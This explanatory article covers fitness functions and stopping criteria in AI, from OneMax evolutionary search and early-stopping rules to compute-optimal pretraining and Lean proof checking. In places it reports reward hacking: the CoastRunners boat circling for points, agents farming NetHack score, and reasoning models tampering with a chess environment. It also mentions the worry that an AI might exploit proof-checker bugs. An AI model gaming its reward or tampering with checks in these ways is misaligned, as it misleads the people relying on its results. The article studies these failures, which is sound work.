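# Fitness functions and stopping criteria for general-purpose AI

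## What are a fitness function and a stopping criterion?

A fitness function gives each candidate solution or model a score, which a search or training run is designed to raise. A stopping criterion is a rule for when to end a search, training run or task. The word "fitness" comes from evolutionary algorithms, which are search methods that imitate natural selection. Other branches of artificial intelligence have their own words for the same thing. The general term is *objective*, meaning the quantity that training raises or lowers.

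Anyone who trains an AI system has to choose a fitness function and a stopping criterion. Training mechanically changes the system in whatever direction improves its score on the fitness function, until the stopping criterion is met. The choices are fairly simple for a chess program, because a game has a winner. They are much harder for the systems that people now use to write code, give advice, translate and do research, because there is no agreed single measure of doing all of that well.

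### The evolutionary loop

Eiben and Smith's textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* describes the loop common to evolutionary algorithms. A program creates a set of random candidates and scores each one with the fitness function. It then selects some of the better candidates as parents and makes new candidates by combining them or changing them at random. It scores the new candidates and picks which ones go into the next round, or generation. Selection usually depends only on the score, so anything the score leaves out doesn't affect which candidates survive.

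Researchers often study the loop on a toy problem called OneMax: find a string of bits, each 0 or 1, that consists only of ones. The fitness of a string is the number of ones in it. For strings of 20 bits there are 1,048,576 possibilities, and the best fitness is 20. The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, has one parent and one child per round and works like this:

1. Generate a random string of 20 bits and count its ones. On average there will be ten.
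2. Copy the string, and flip each bit of the copy with a probability of 1 in 20, so that one bit changes on average.
3. Count the ones in the copy. If it has at least as many as the original, keep the copy; otherwise keep the original.
4. Go back to step 2.

Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, give the average number of rounds for a string of n bits as e·n·ln n − 1.893n + (e/2)·ln n + 0.598, plus an error that shrinks as n grows. For 20 bits, that is about 130 rounds, compared with about a million for drawing strings at random. Weise, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Fitness Assignment*, ran a slightly faster variant 3,333 times at each length from 3 to 333 bits, and their averages matched the formula after they adjusted it for the variant.

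The search is fast because the score gives partial credit. A useful fitness function has to favour steps towards the goal as well as the goal itself. If the fitness were 1 for the string of 20 ones and 0 for everything else, the other 1,048,575 strings would all tie, and selection could not guide the search until it found the answer by chance.

The loop does not end on its own. A programmer can stop the search when the fitness reaches 20, but only because the best possible score is known in advance. The search is random, so no run is certain to reach 20 by a given round. Eiben and Smith advise pairing a target with a second condition that is sure to occur.

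One such condition is a set number of rounds without progress. This limit affects how often a search stops too early. At 19 ones, the only change that helps is to flip the last zero and leave the other 19 bits alone, which has about a 1.9% chance of happening each round. With a limit of 30 rounds, about 56% of the searches that reach 19 ones would stop there. With a limit of 200 rounds, about 2% would.

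The other common stopping criterion is a budget, such as 100 rounds. It always ends the search, but it does so regardless of progress. A budget of 100 rounds would stop many runs too early, while with a budget of 10,000, most rounds would happen after the string was already perfect.

Real software offers many more variations. In *Quantitative Performance Analysis of Stopping Criteria for CMA-ES*, Tanabe (2026) counts 15 stopping criteria in one popular library for CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary algorithm: three budgets, five criteria that depend only on fitness values, and seven that depend on whether the algorithm's internal settings have stabilized or become unstable. For searches with several objectives, most studies just set a budget, according to *Benchmarking Stopping Criteria for Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2026).

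These rules mostly detect that progress has slowed, but a slow search may still be worth continuing. *Cost-aware Stopping and Benchmarking for Evolutionary Optimization* (Li, Branke and Doan, 2026) describes a method that fits a curve to the best score so far, predicts the gain from one more generation, and compares that gain with the cost of producing it. In the method's standard setting, the search ends when the predicted gain has failed to exceed the cost for five generations in a row. In the 20-bit example, the expected gain from the next round of a search at 19 ones is 0.019 of a one. Whether that gain is worth having depends on the cost of a round and how much the last bit matters, and neither can be determined from the fitness values alone.

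### Loss and reward

In supervised learning, developers give a model examples with known answers, such as emails labeled "spam" or "not spam". The *loss* is a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct ones. With one common loss, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11 on that example, and a model that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. The training algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) would reduce the loss, changes them all slightly in the directions that reduce it, and repeats. These changes are calculated, unlike random mutations, but the loss still serves as the fitness function because it alone determines which version of the model counts as better. Lower loss is better, so putting a minus sign in front of it gives a measure where higher is better, as with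 fitness.

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts by trial and error, without model answers, and receives a number, the *reward*, for what happens. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative rewards for breaking it. Training makes behaviour more likely if it collects more reward over time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the method relies on the user to define a reward that encourages the right behaviour. Many researchers work from the "reward hypothesis", the idea that every goal can be expressed as a single running total of reward. The survey adds that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal.

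### Overfitting and the validation set

Developers ultimately want a model that does well on new cases, not just one with a low loss on its training examples. A spam filter, for example, is useful if it sorts tomorrow's mail. Developers therefore divide their examples into a *training set*, which the model learns from, and a *validation set*, which they keep out of training and use to estimate how well the model does on new cases.

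*Overfitting* occurs when a model learns patterns that hold in the training set but not elsewhere. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* compares it to meeting only two orange cats, both unfriendly, and concluding that orange cats are unfriendly. It also gives a more extreme example, in which a model is trained on a standard set of handwritten digit images whose labels have been shuffled so that they no longer have anything to do with the pictures. The training loss still goes down, because the model can memorise the images one by one, but the validation loss does not improve.

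With ordinary data, performance on the validation set rises to a peak and then gets worse, while the training loss keeps falling. Many stopping criteria for training are based on detecting that peak. The validation set also becomes less reliable with use, because each time developers change a setting based on a validation result, a little information about those examples leaks into the model. Developers therefore keep a separate *test set* for one final check.

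### Goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

The training loss is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of their actual goal. Fresh examples reveal the difference between the two in overfitting, but other proxies are wrong on fresh examples too. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants everything put where it belongs, but the reward depends on how much clutter is visible. Dharna and colleagues note that the robot could then do well by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Testing it in a hundred new houses would not reveal the fault if the test also counted visible clutter.

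Sometimes the real goal can't serve as the fitness function because success is too rare to learn from. In NetHack, a difficult computer game, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but it happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for it learns nothing. Researchers commonly use the game's score instead, which includes points for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. Other goals are too hard to specify, such as a suitably polite tone of conversation, an example given by Dharna and colleagues.

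*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In England, for example, the government set ambulance services a target of reaching the most urgent calls within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* describes a common view that arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure. There were also allegations that some services concentrated their ambulances in densely populated areas, where they could meet the target more often, at the expense of patients in the countryside. A fast response is usually a sign of a good ambulance service, but it became a less reliable sign when services were under pressure to meet the target.

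*Reward hacking* occurs when an AI agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. A well-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also get points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers rewarded an agent for points, assuming that these would reflect success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The agent could exploit the points because targets on this course reappear and a boat can circle back to them, though the points themselves were not obviously a bad choice.

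Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the true value of output y in situation x, which nobody can observe directly, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy reward. The proxy is faulty whenever it ranks two outputs differently from r\*. They call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap, but the ranking is more informative, because multiplying every proxy reward by ten would change the gap without changing which output ranks higher.

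A narrower definition of reward hacking requires that raising the proxy makes the true result worse. A harmless trick that earned extra points would count under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. Early in training, the proxy and the true result often rise together, which is why proxies are useful. *Over-optimisation* is continuing to train after a higher proxy score no longer means a better result.

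### Narrow and general-purpose systems

A *narrow system* handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. A *general-purpose system* is meant to perform many kinds of task, including some that its makers did not list. The large language models behind today's AI assistants are the main example. Developers first train them to predict text from the internet, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. The difference between narrow and general-purpose systems is one of degree, since even a spam filter has to handle many languages and kinds of fraud, but the filter's makers can still write down what a right answer is.

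With either kind of system, "stopping" can mean three things. A training run stops when the model's parameters no longer change. An agent stops work on a task when it delivers a result or reaches a limit on time or money, which can happen thousands of times a day after training is over. A development effort stops when the people in charge decide that the system meets their goal, perhaps after many training runs. One can end without the others. For example, a company may run out of computing time for a training run and still be far from the system it wants.

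In work on the board game Go, the training, the individual games and the research effort all had clear endings. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the company DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, trained for 40 days, and every game it played ended under the rules of Go. The long effort to build a program that could defeat a top professional had an endpoint that anyone could check, which DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo reached in 2016 by beating Lee Sedol.

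The breadth of general-purpose AI makes both the fitness function and the stopping criterion harder to choose. Someone has to decide how much a better translation counts against a worse piece of code, and some tasks have no accepted score. Wang and colleagues describe the usual training methods as compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and many other qualities into one number. Very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can then receive the same reward. Deciding when to stop is hard because one skill may still be improving when another has begun to decline, and because there is no known best score, as there is for a string of 20 bits.

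## Why is success easy to measure in some tasks?

In 1973 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, described a class of problems he called *well-structured*. As Roitblat (2025) summarises it in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, a well-structured problem has a definite test for a proposed solution, a set of possible states from the start to the goal, and a set of moves that lead from one state to another. Chess fits this description because the rules define the legal moves, both players can see the whole position, and a program can tell whether a position is checkmate. The game doesn't need a physical board, so two programs can play each other without anyone present.

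Many other problems are ill-structured. Roitblat gives the example of protecting Venice from the sea, which could be done by raising the city or by putting barriers at the entrance to the lagoon. Nobody has a complete list of the options, and the effects of any choice may take years to appear. Roitblat notes that when people apply AI to a problem like this, they usually simplify it into a well-structured one first. The computer may then solve the simplified problem without solving the original.

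A definite test does not always make a solution easy to find. Roitblat describes a puzzle in which someone cuts two opposite corners off a 64-square checkerboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Checking a proposed arrangement is easy, but every arrangement fails, and the failures don't show why. The missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, but each domino covers one of each. Someone who notices this can stop at once, while a program that only tries arrangements has to work through all of them first.

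### Wei's five properties

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that some answers, such as a sudoku solution, are much easier to check than to find. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Preparation can make checking easier, as with an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of test cases for a programming exercise.

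According to Wei's "verifier's law", how easily developers can train AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. He divides verifiability into five properties, which the table applies to three tasks.

| Property | Winning at chess | Packing 11 hexagons | Advice on a diet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth: people agree on what a good solution is | Yes, the rules define a win | Yes, a smaller outer hexagon is better | Partly; people weigh health, cost and pleasure differently |
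| Fast checking: a check takes seconds | Yes for a finished game, no for a single move | Yes | No, it can take years |
| Scalable checking: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only to a degree, since each trial needs volunteers |
| Low noise: the check closely tracks quality | One game says little about a player's strength, but thousands say a lot | Yes, apart from rounding errors | No, people respond differently and may not keep to the diet |
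| Graded reward: solutions can be ranked | Only win, draw or loss for one game, but finer over many games | Yes, by side length | Yes for weight or blood pressure, but these are proxies for health |

Even in chess, small improvements take many games to detect. If a new version of a program beats the old one in 52% of games, ignoring draws, the random error after 100 games is about five percentage points, which hides the improvement. After 2,500 games, the error is about one point. A computer can play 2,500 games quickly, but running that many diet trials would be a huge undertaking.

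### Packing hexagons with AlphaEvolve

The hexagon task is to fit 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible larger one, without overlaps. Researchers have given this problem to AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system developed by Google. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several.

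AlphaEvolve maintains a population of computer programs. A large language model rewrites some of the better ones. The fitness function is an evaluator that runs the new versions and scores them. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is itself a search method. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good solution, and its score is the score of the best solution it finds.

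A packing of 11 hexagons consists of 33 numbers, with two coordinates and an angle for each hexagon. A validity check like the one in *DeltaEvolve* (2026), which describes another evolutionary system, checks all 55 pairs of hexagons for overlap and tests whether each of the 11 lies inside the outer hexagon. Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, discard packings that fail and use minus the outer hexagon's side length as the fitness, so a smaller outer hexagon scores higher.

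The best packing people had found needed an outer side of 3.9434. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 3.9301, conventional optimisation software then reached 3.9249, and Kravatskiy and colleagues' system reached 3.9245. The score reliably ranks any two of these packings, but a researcher who had reached 3.9301 could not have told from the score alone how much further improvement was possible, or whether to stop. Comparing areas shows only that the outer side must be at least √11, or about 3.317, which is far below the best of these results. Deciding when to stop is easier when searching for a string of 20 ones, because the best possible score is known in advance.

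Overfitting matters less in these tasks than it does for a spam filter because, as Wei points out, researchers want to solve one particular problem, so the training case and the test case are the same. The method may still fail on other problems. When Kravatskiy and colleagues took the best program a comparison system had evolved for 11 hexagons and ran it on 12, it produced overlapping hexagons. Their own program, also evolved for 11, set records for 12, 15 and 16.

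Graded reward seems to matter in practice. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when small changes to a solution usually make small changes to its score, and that it sometimes performs poorly otherwise.

### What could "proportional" mean?

Wei says that the ease of training is proportional to verifiability, but he gives no unit for either quantity and no rule for combining the five properties, so we can't tell whether a task that is twice as verifiable is twice as easy to train on. He also says that the ability to train AI is proportional to "whether" a task has the properties, but a yes-or-no answer can't be proportional to anything.

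If training needs N attempts, each check takes t seconds, and m checks can run at once, the checking takes N × t / m seconds. Checking a million packings at one second each on 100 machines takes less than three hours. Testing a million diets in two-year trials, with 1,000 trials running at once, would take 2,000 years.

When the random error (noise) in each check doubles, averaging it out to the same precision takes four times as many checks. Agreement on what counts as a good answer has no obvious unit. The number of attempts, N, also depends on how hard the task is to solve, which can differ enormously between two tasks that are equally easy to check.

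A weaker reading is that, other things being equal, AI learns a task more easily if its answers are easier to check. There is good reason to believe this, since quick and accurate checks let a model learn from many attempts. Wei also cites benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Almost all the popular ones of the past decade had the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison, so they can't show how much checkability contributed to AI's success.

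The claim that AI will solve every solvable, easily checked task has no deadline, so no failure so far could disprove it. Wei's more specific belief, that AI will solve the problems with all five properties within a few years, is easier to test.

Verifier's law is a useful rule of thumb for where AI will advance quickly, but it does not reliably predict how much progress AI will make on tasks that are hard to check. In 2016 the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton argued, in KDnuggets' *The Hard Problems AI Can't (Yet) Touch*, that AI had succeeded mainly where people agreed on one number to maximise. He asked what that number would be for a doctor, who has to weigh a longer life against the loss of a limb. He also gave the example of conversation, where a chatbot rewarded for engagement might achieve it by trolling. Language models have since become very good at conversation, although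 no one has settled what number they should maximise. Their developers trained them on measurable substitutes, beginning with how well they predict text.

### Breadth and checkability

Success can be easy to check in a broad field as well as in narrow tasks like chess and hexagon packing. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice, a computer does this checking. His examples of formalised theorems include the four-colour theorem about maps, the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, and Fermat's Last Theorem about whole numbers. A proof checker can handle all these subjects because it applies the same logical rules to each. It also doesn't need to weigh one kind of success against another, because it only determines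 whether a proof is valid.

Judging a short story is a much narrower task, but it is hard. Reading the story may take 20 minutes, but readers can disagree about whether it is good, and the same reader may change their mind on a second reading. A program can check the spelling and the length, but a dull story can pass both checks. Developers who want a model to write better stories therefore have to train it on the judgement of a person or another model.

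| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Packing 11 hexagons | Judging one short story |
| **Broad** | Proving theorems in a formal language | Giving advice on any subject |

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, a proof checker determined whether a very large piece of AI-written work was finished. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed. It says that the function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at inputs whose real part is 1/2.

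The goal was already in place. The previous year, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The day after the release, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

1. Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement.
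2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, some of them written independently in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

The checks were fast for a proof of this size. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one checker accepted the whole proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three, both on powerful computers. A third checked all 175,187 files separately. It reached its default step limit on five files, which passed when he raised the limit. Reaching the limit was not evidence against the proof, because the checker had not finished checking those files.

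The proof also fits poorly with a literal reading of verifier's law. The final test gives no graded reward, since it rejects a proof with one missing step just as it rejects nonsense. A computer can check each intermediate result, but those checks don't show whether the full proof is any closer. The same checkers also accept proofs of school exercises, so ease of checking can't explain why a school exercise took minutes and this proof took more than a century and a half.

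People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The faulty version also allows zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no valid proof of it can exist.

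A checker can also accept a proof of a theorem other than the one readers care about. According to Xena, of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who read only "checked in Lean" could easily have been misled.

The checking software can have faults as well. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a series of bugs that people found in Lean's core checker and other checkers in 2026, as AI became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unasked. In response, he built a checker that comes with its own proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. His checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof.

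### Exact scores for the wrong goal

A score can be quick, exact and easy to compare while measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a boat that circled a lagoon for points in CoastRunners, a game the researchers had included in an internal benchmark of racing games. The score counted the points without error, but it didn't measure how well the boat raced.

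In principle, Wei's low-noise property excludes this failure, because it requires a check that closely tracks quality. But by Goodhart's law, a check can lose that property during training. A high score may well indicate good racing among people who are trying to finish, but not in an agent trained only to maximize its score.

Points for partial progress are still useful when success is rare, as in NetHack. DeepMind (2020) notes that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, each position on the course has a value, and the agent receives the change in value as it moves. A boat that earns ten points by moving forward loses them on the way back, so a full circle earns nothing.

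Chess has a definite winner. But in 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some reasoning models tampered with the game's environment when asked to beat a strong chess program.

Mathematicians disagree about whether a valid proof can be the wrong measure of success. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, they write, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach. AI can now produce solutions without that process. The medallists fear that a rapid stream of true-or-false results could damage the field, and they object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks.

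Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of this but not with the ranking of goals. He writes that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, while the reverse is true for others. As an example of understanding gained without a solution, he describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand polynomials.

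Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that machine-made proofs can give them more to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but points out that universities have long judged researchers by counting papers and citations.

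These replies do not rebut the medallists' central point, because a checker tests whether a proof is valid, not whether anyone has learned from it. How much this matters depends on the proof's purpose. An engineer who needs to know whether a formula is correct may need only the check. The closest the declaration comes to a stopping criterion for understanding is a textbook account that students can follow, and no program can certify in a day that an account meets that standard.

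## How is the stopping point chosen when the error can be measured?

Developers can end training when the error on the validation set begins to rise, which is called *early stopping*. In the simplest version, they check the validation error every few *epochs*, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. They stop as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check, and keep the model from that check.

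But real validation errors go up and down, so the first rise is often a false alarm. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) shows the error curve of a small neural network trained on data about glass. The curve has 16 separate low points before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, and the lowest is at epoch 205. Stopping at epoch 400 takes about seven times as long as stopping shortly after the first deep dip at epoch 45, and lowers the error by 1.1%.

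### Three families of stopping rule

Prechelt compared rules that differ in how much bad news they tolerate. Two of his three families use the *generalisation loss*, which is the percentage by which the current validation error exceeds the lowest one so far:

GL(t) = 100 · (E_va(t) / E_opt(t) − 1)

Here E_va(t) is the validation error after epoch t, and E_opt(t) is the lowest validation error up to that point.

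- **GL** rules stop when the generalisation loss passes a threshold, such as 2% for GL2 or 5% for GL5.
- **PQ** rules divide the generalisation loss by a measure of recent progress on the training set, and stop when the result passes a threshold. Prechelt's reasoning was that a rise in validation error is more likely to reverse while the network is still learning quickly.
- **UP** rules stop when the validation error has risen at several checks in a row, by any amount. UP2 requires two rises. The checks are five epochs apart.

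Suppose six successive checks give validation errors of 10.0, 9.6, 9.5, 9.7, 9.75 and 9.4:

| Check | Validation error | Lowest so far | Generalisation loss | Rises in a row | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0% | 0 | All continue |
| 2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0% | 0 | All continue |
| 3 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0% | 0 | All continue |
| 4 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 2.1% | 1 | GL2 stops |
| 5 | 9.75 | 9.5 | 2.6% | 2 | UP2 stops |
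| 6 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0% | 0 | GL5 continues |

All these rules return the network with the lowest validation error, which may not be the last one. GL2 and UP2 therefore both return the network with an error of 9.5. GL5 returns one with an error of 9.4, about 1% lower, but training then continues until the error exceeds 9.87.

Whether a PQ rule would stop training depends on the training error. Prechelt measures progress by how far the average training error over the last five epochs lies above the lowest of the five, in parts per thousand. If the average is 1% above the lowest, progress is 10, and the quotient at the fourth check is 2.1 / 10 = 0.21. If it is only 0.1% above, progress is 1 and the quotient is 2.1. PQ1, which has a threshold of 1, would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

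Many software libraries now offer a similar rule with a setting called *patience*, the number of checks the program waits for a new best result. In the example, a patience of 2 ends the run at 9.75, while a patience of 3 lets it reach 9.4. Patience differs from an UP rule when the error rises and falls. With errors of 9.5, 9.7, 9.6 and 9.65, a patience of 3 ends the run because three checks have passed without a new best, but UP2 lets it continue because the error has not risen twice in a row.

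None of Prechelt's rules is guaranteed to end a run, so he also stopped training when progress had almost ceased, or after 3,000 epochs at most.

### What does a slower rule gain?

Prechelt tested 14 rules on 12 problems with real data on subjects such as cancer, diabetes and soybeans. Each problem had between 214 and 7,200 examples. He used half of them for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for the final test. He made 1,296 training runs, using three ways of dividing each dataset, 12 network designs and three runs of each combination. He applied all 14 rules to every run, so no rule benefited from easier runs.

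The table shows averages for six of the 14 rules, with training time and test error relative to GL2. The last column is the share of runs in which a rule reached the lowest validation error of all 14.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
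| PQ3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP8 | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Going from UP2 to PQ3 reduces the test error by about 4% and takes about four times as long. Much of the extra training doesn't improve the result. With GL5, for example, training typically lasts more than twice as long as it takes to reach the network that is returned. Prechelt recommends a fast rule unless a small improvement is worth a large increase in training time. He prefers the GL rules for people who plan to train several networks and keep the best, because these rules are relatively likely to find the best result for the time they take.

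The validation set also has to resemble the cases that matter. Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a companion chapter on the same experiments, reports that the GL rules had great trouble with the "building" problem. One of the three datasets for that problem was the only one in the study that kept its examples in chronological order instead of dividing them at random. A better threshold can't fully make up for a validation set drawn from the wrong period, or for a score that is only a prediction of what people would like.

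### Why do these rules seldom apply to pretraining?

*Pretraining* is the stage in which a large language model learns to predict text, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers often show the model each passage only about once. According to data collected by the research organisation Epoch AI, Meta trained LLaMA-65B on slightly more than one pass through its text in 2023, and Skywork-13B was trained on about half of its 6 trillion tokens.

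When each training passage is new, the model can't have lowered its loss by memorising it. The training loss is then a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text, and the gap between the two that reveals overfitting doesn't appear. Prechelt had already cited theoretical work showing that early stopping is not useful when there are very many examples.

The loss can keep falling for a very long time. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), it drops sharply at first and then declines steadily until the end of a 7.1-trillion-token run. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with 150 million parameters on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss did not level off. A patience rule would have been unlikely to end either run. In such cases, a budget usually determines the stopping point.

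### The compute-optimal rule of 2022

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the budget for a large training run is often known in advance, because developers know how many chips they have and for how long. Developers must then divide that budget between a larger model and more text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed C, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on.

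Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the final loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even with a perfect model, since nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concluded that model size and the number of training tokens should grow in equal proportion, which developers turned into a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter.

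They then tested the idea against Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Using about the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their fitted values (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

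The formula has no best value of D because the predicted loss keeps falling as D increases. Doubling Chinchilla's text to 2.8 trillion tokens, for example, would lower the predicted loss by another 0.03. Only the limit on C sets a stopping point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget.

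### Running costs and longer training

Developers also pay to run a model after training it. Each token the model then reads or writes takes about 2N operations, so a smaller model saves money every time someone uses it. Sardana and colleagues therefore fixed the quality they wanted and minimised the total operations for training and use, 6ND + 2N·D_inf, where D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process over its lifetime.

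In one example, a developer plans a model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains for longer. The smaller model saves about 2.4 × 10²² operations in use but needs about 0.7 × 10²² more in training, for a net saving of 1.7 × 10²², or 17% of the total. The calculation depends on a forecast of demand, which developers have to make before training begins.

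Practice has moved a long way in this direction. Meta trained both the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, which is 286 tokens per parameter for the small model and 29 for the large one. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of training data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022 among models whose parameters anyone can download. Recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token, and counting only these can make the ratio much higher. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, trained on 484 tokens per active parameter but about 16 per parameter when all parameters are counted.

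Letting a model attempt a problem several times is another reason to train small models for longer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, consider a model that makes k independent attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 27 attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 94% chance of at least one correct answer. A larger model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 51% chance if the compute budget limits it to two attempts.

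Roberts and colleagues compared real models under equal training and running budgets. On a passage-completion task, a 37-million-parameter model trained far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends could make about 27 attempts and scored 49.9%. The best model that followed the rule had 455 million parameters, could make about two attempts, and scored 27.3%. The small, heavily trained models scored higher on all eight tasks. However, every model had fewer than a billion parameters, and the score counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. This measure is most useful when a verifier can pick out the correct answer.

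### The calendar and the learning rate

Time also limits training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a team that starts later with better ones could overtake a team still finishing a very long run. If the trend continues, leading models would reach the nine-month limit in about 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029.

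Developers usually need to plan when a run will end, rather than train until the money or time runs out. The *learning rate* sets how much the training algorithm changes the parameters at each step. Developers commonly lower it towards the end of training, which helps the model settle and reduces its loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss was lowest when the length of this decline matched the planned number of tokens. Stopping such a run halfway produces a worse model than a run planned to be half as long.

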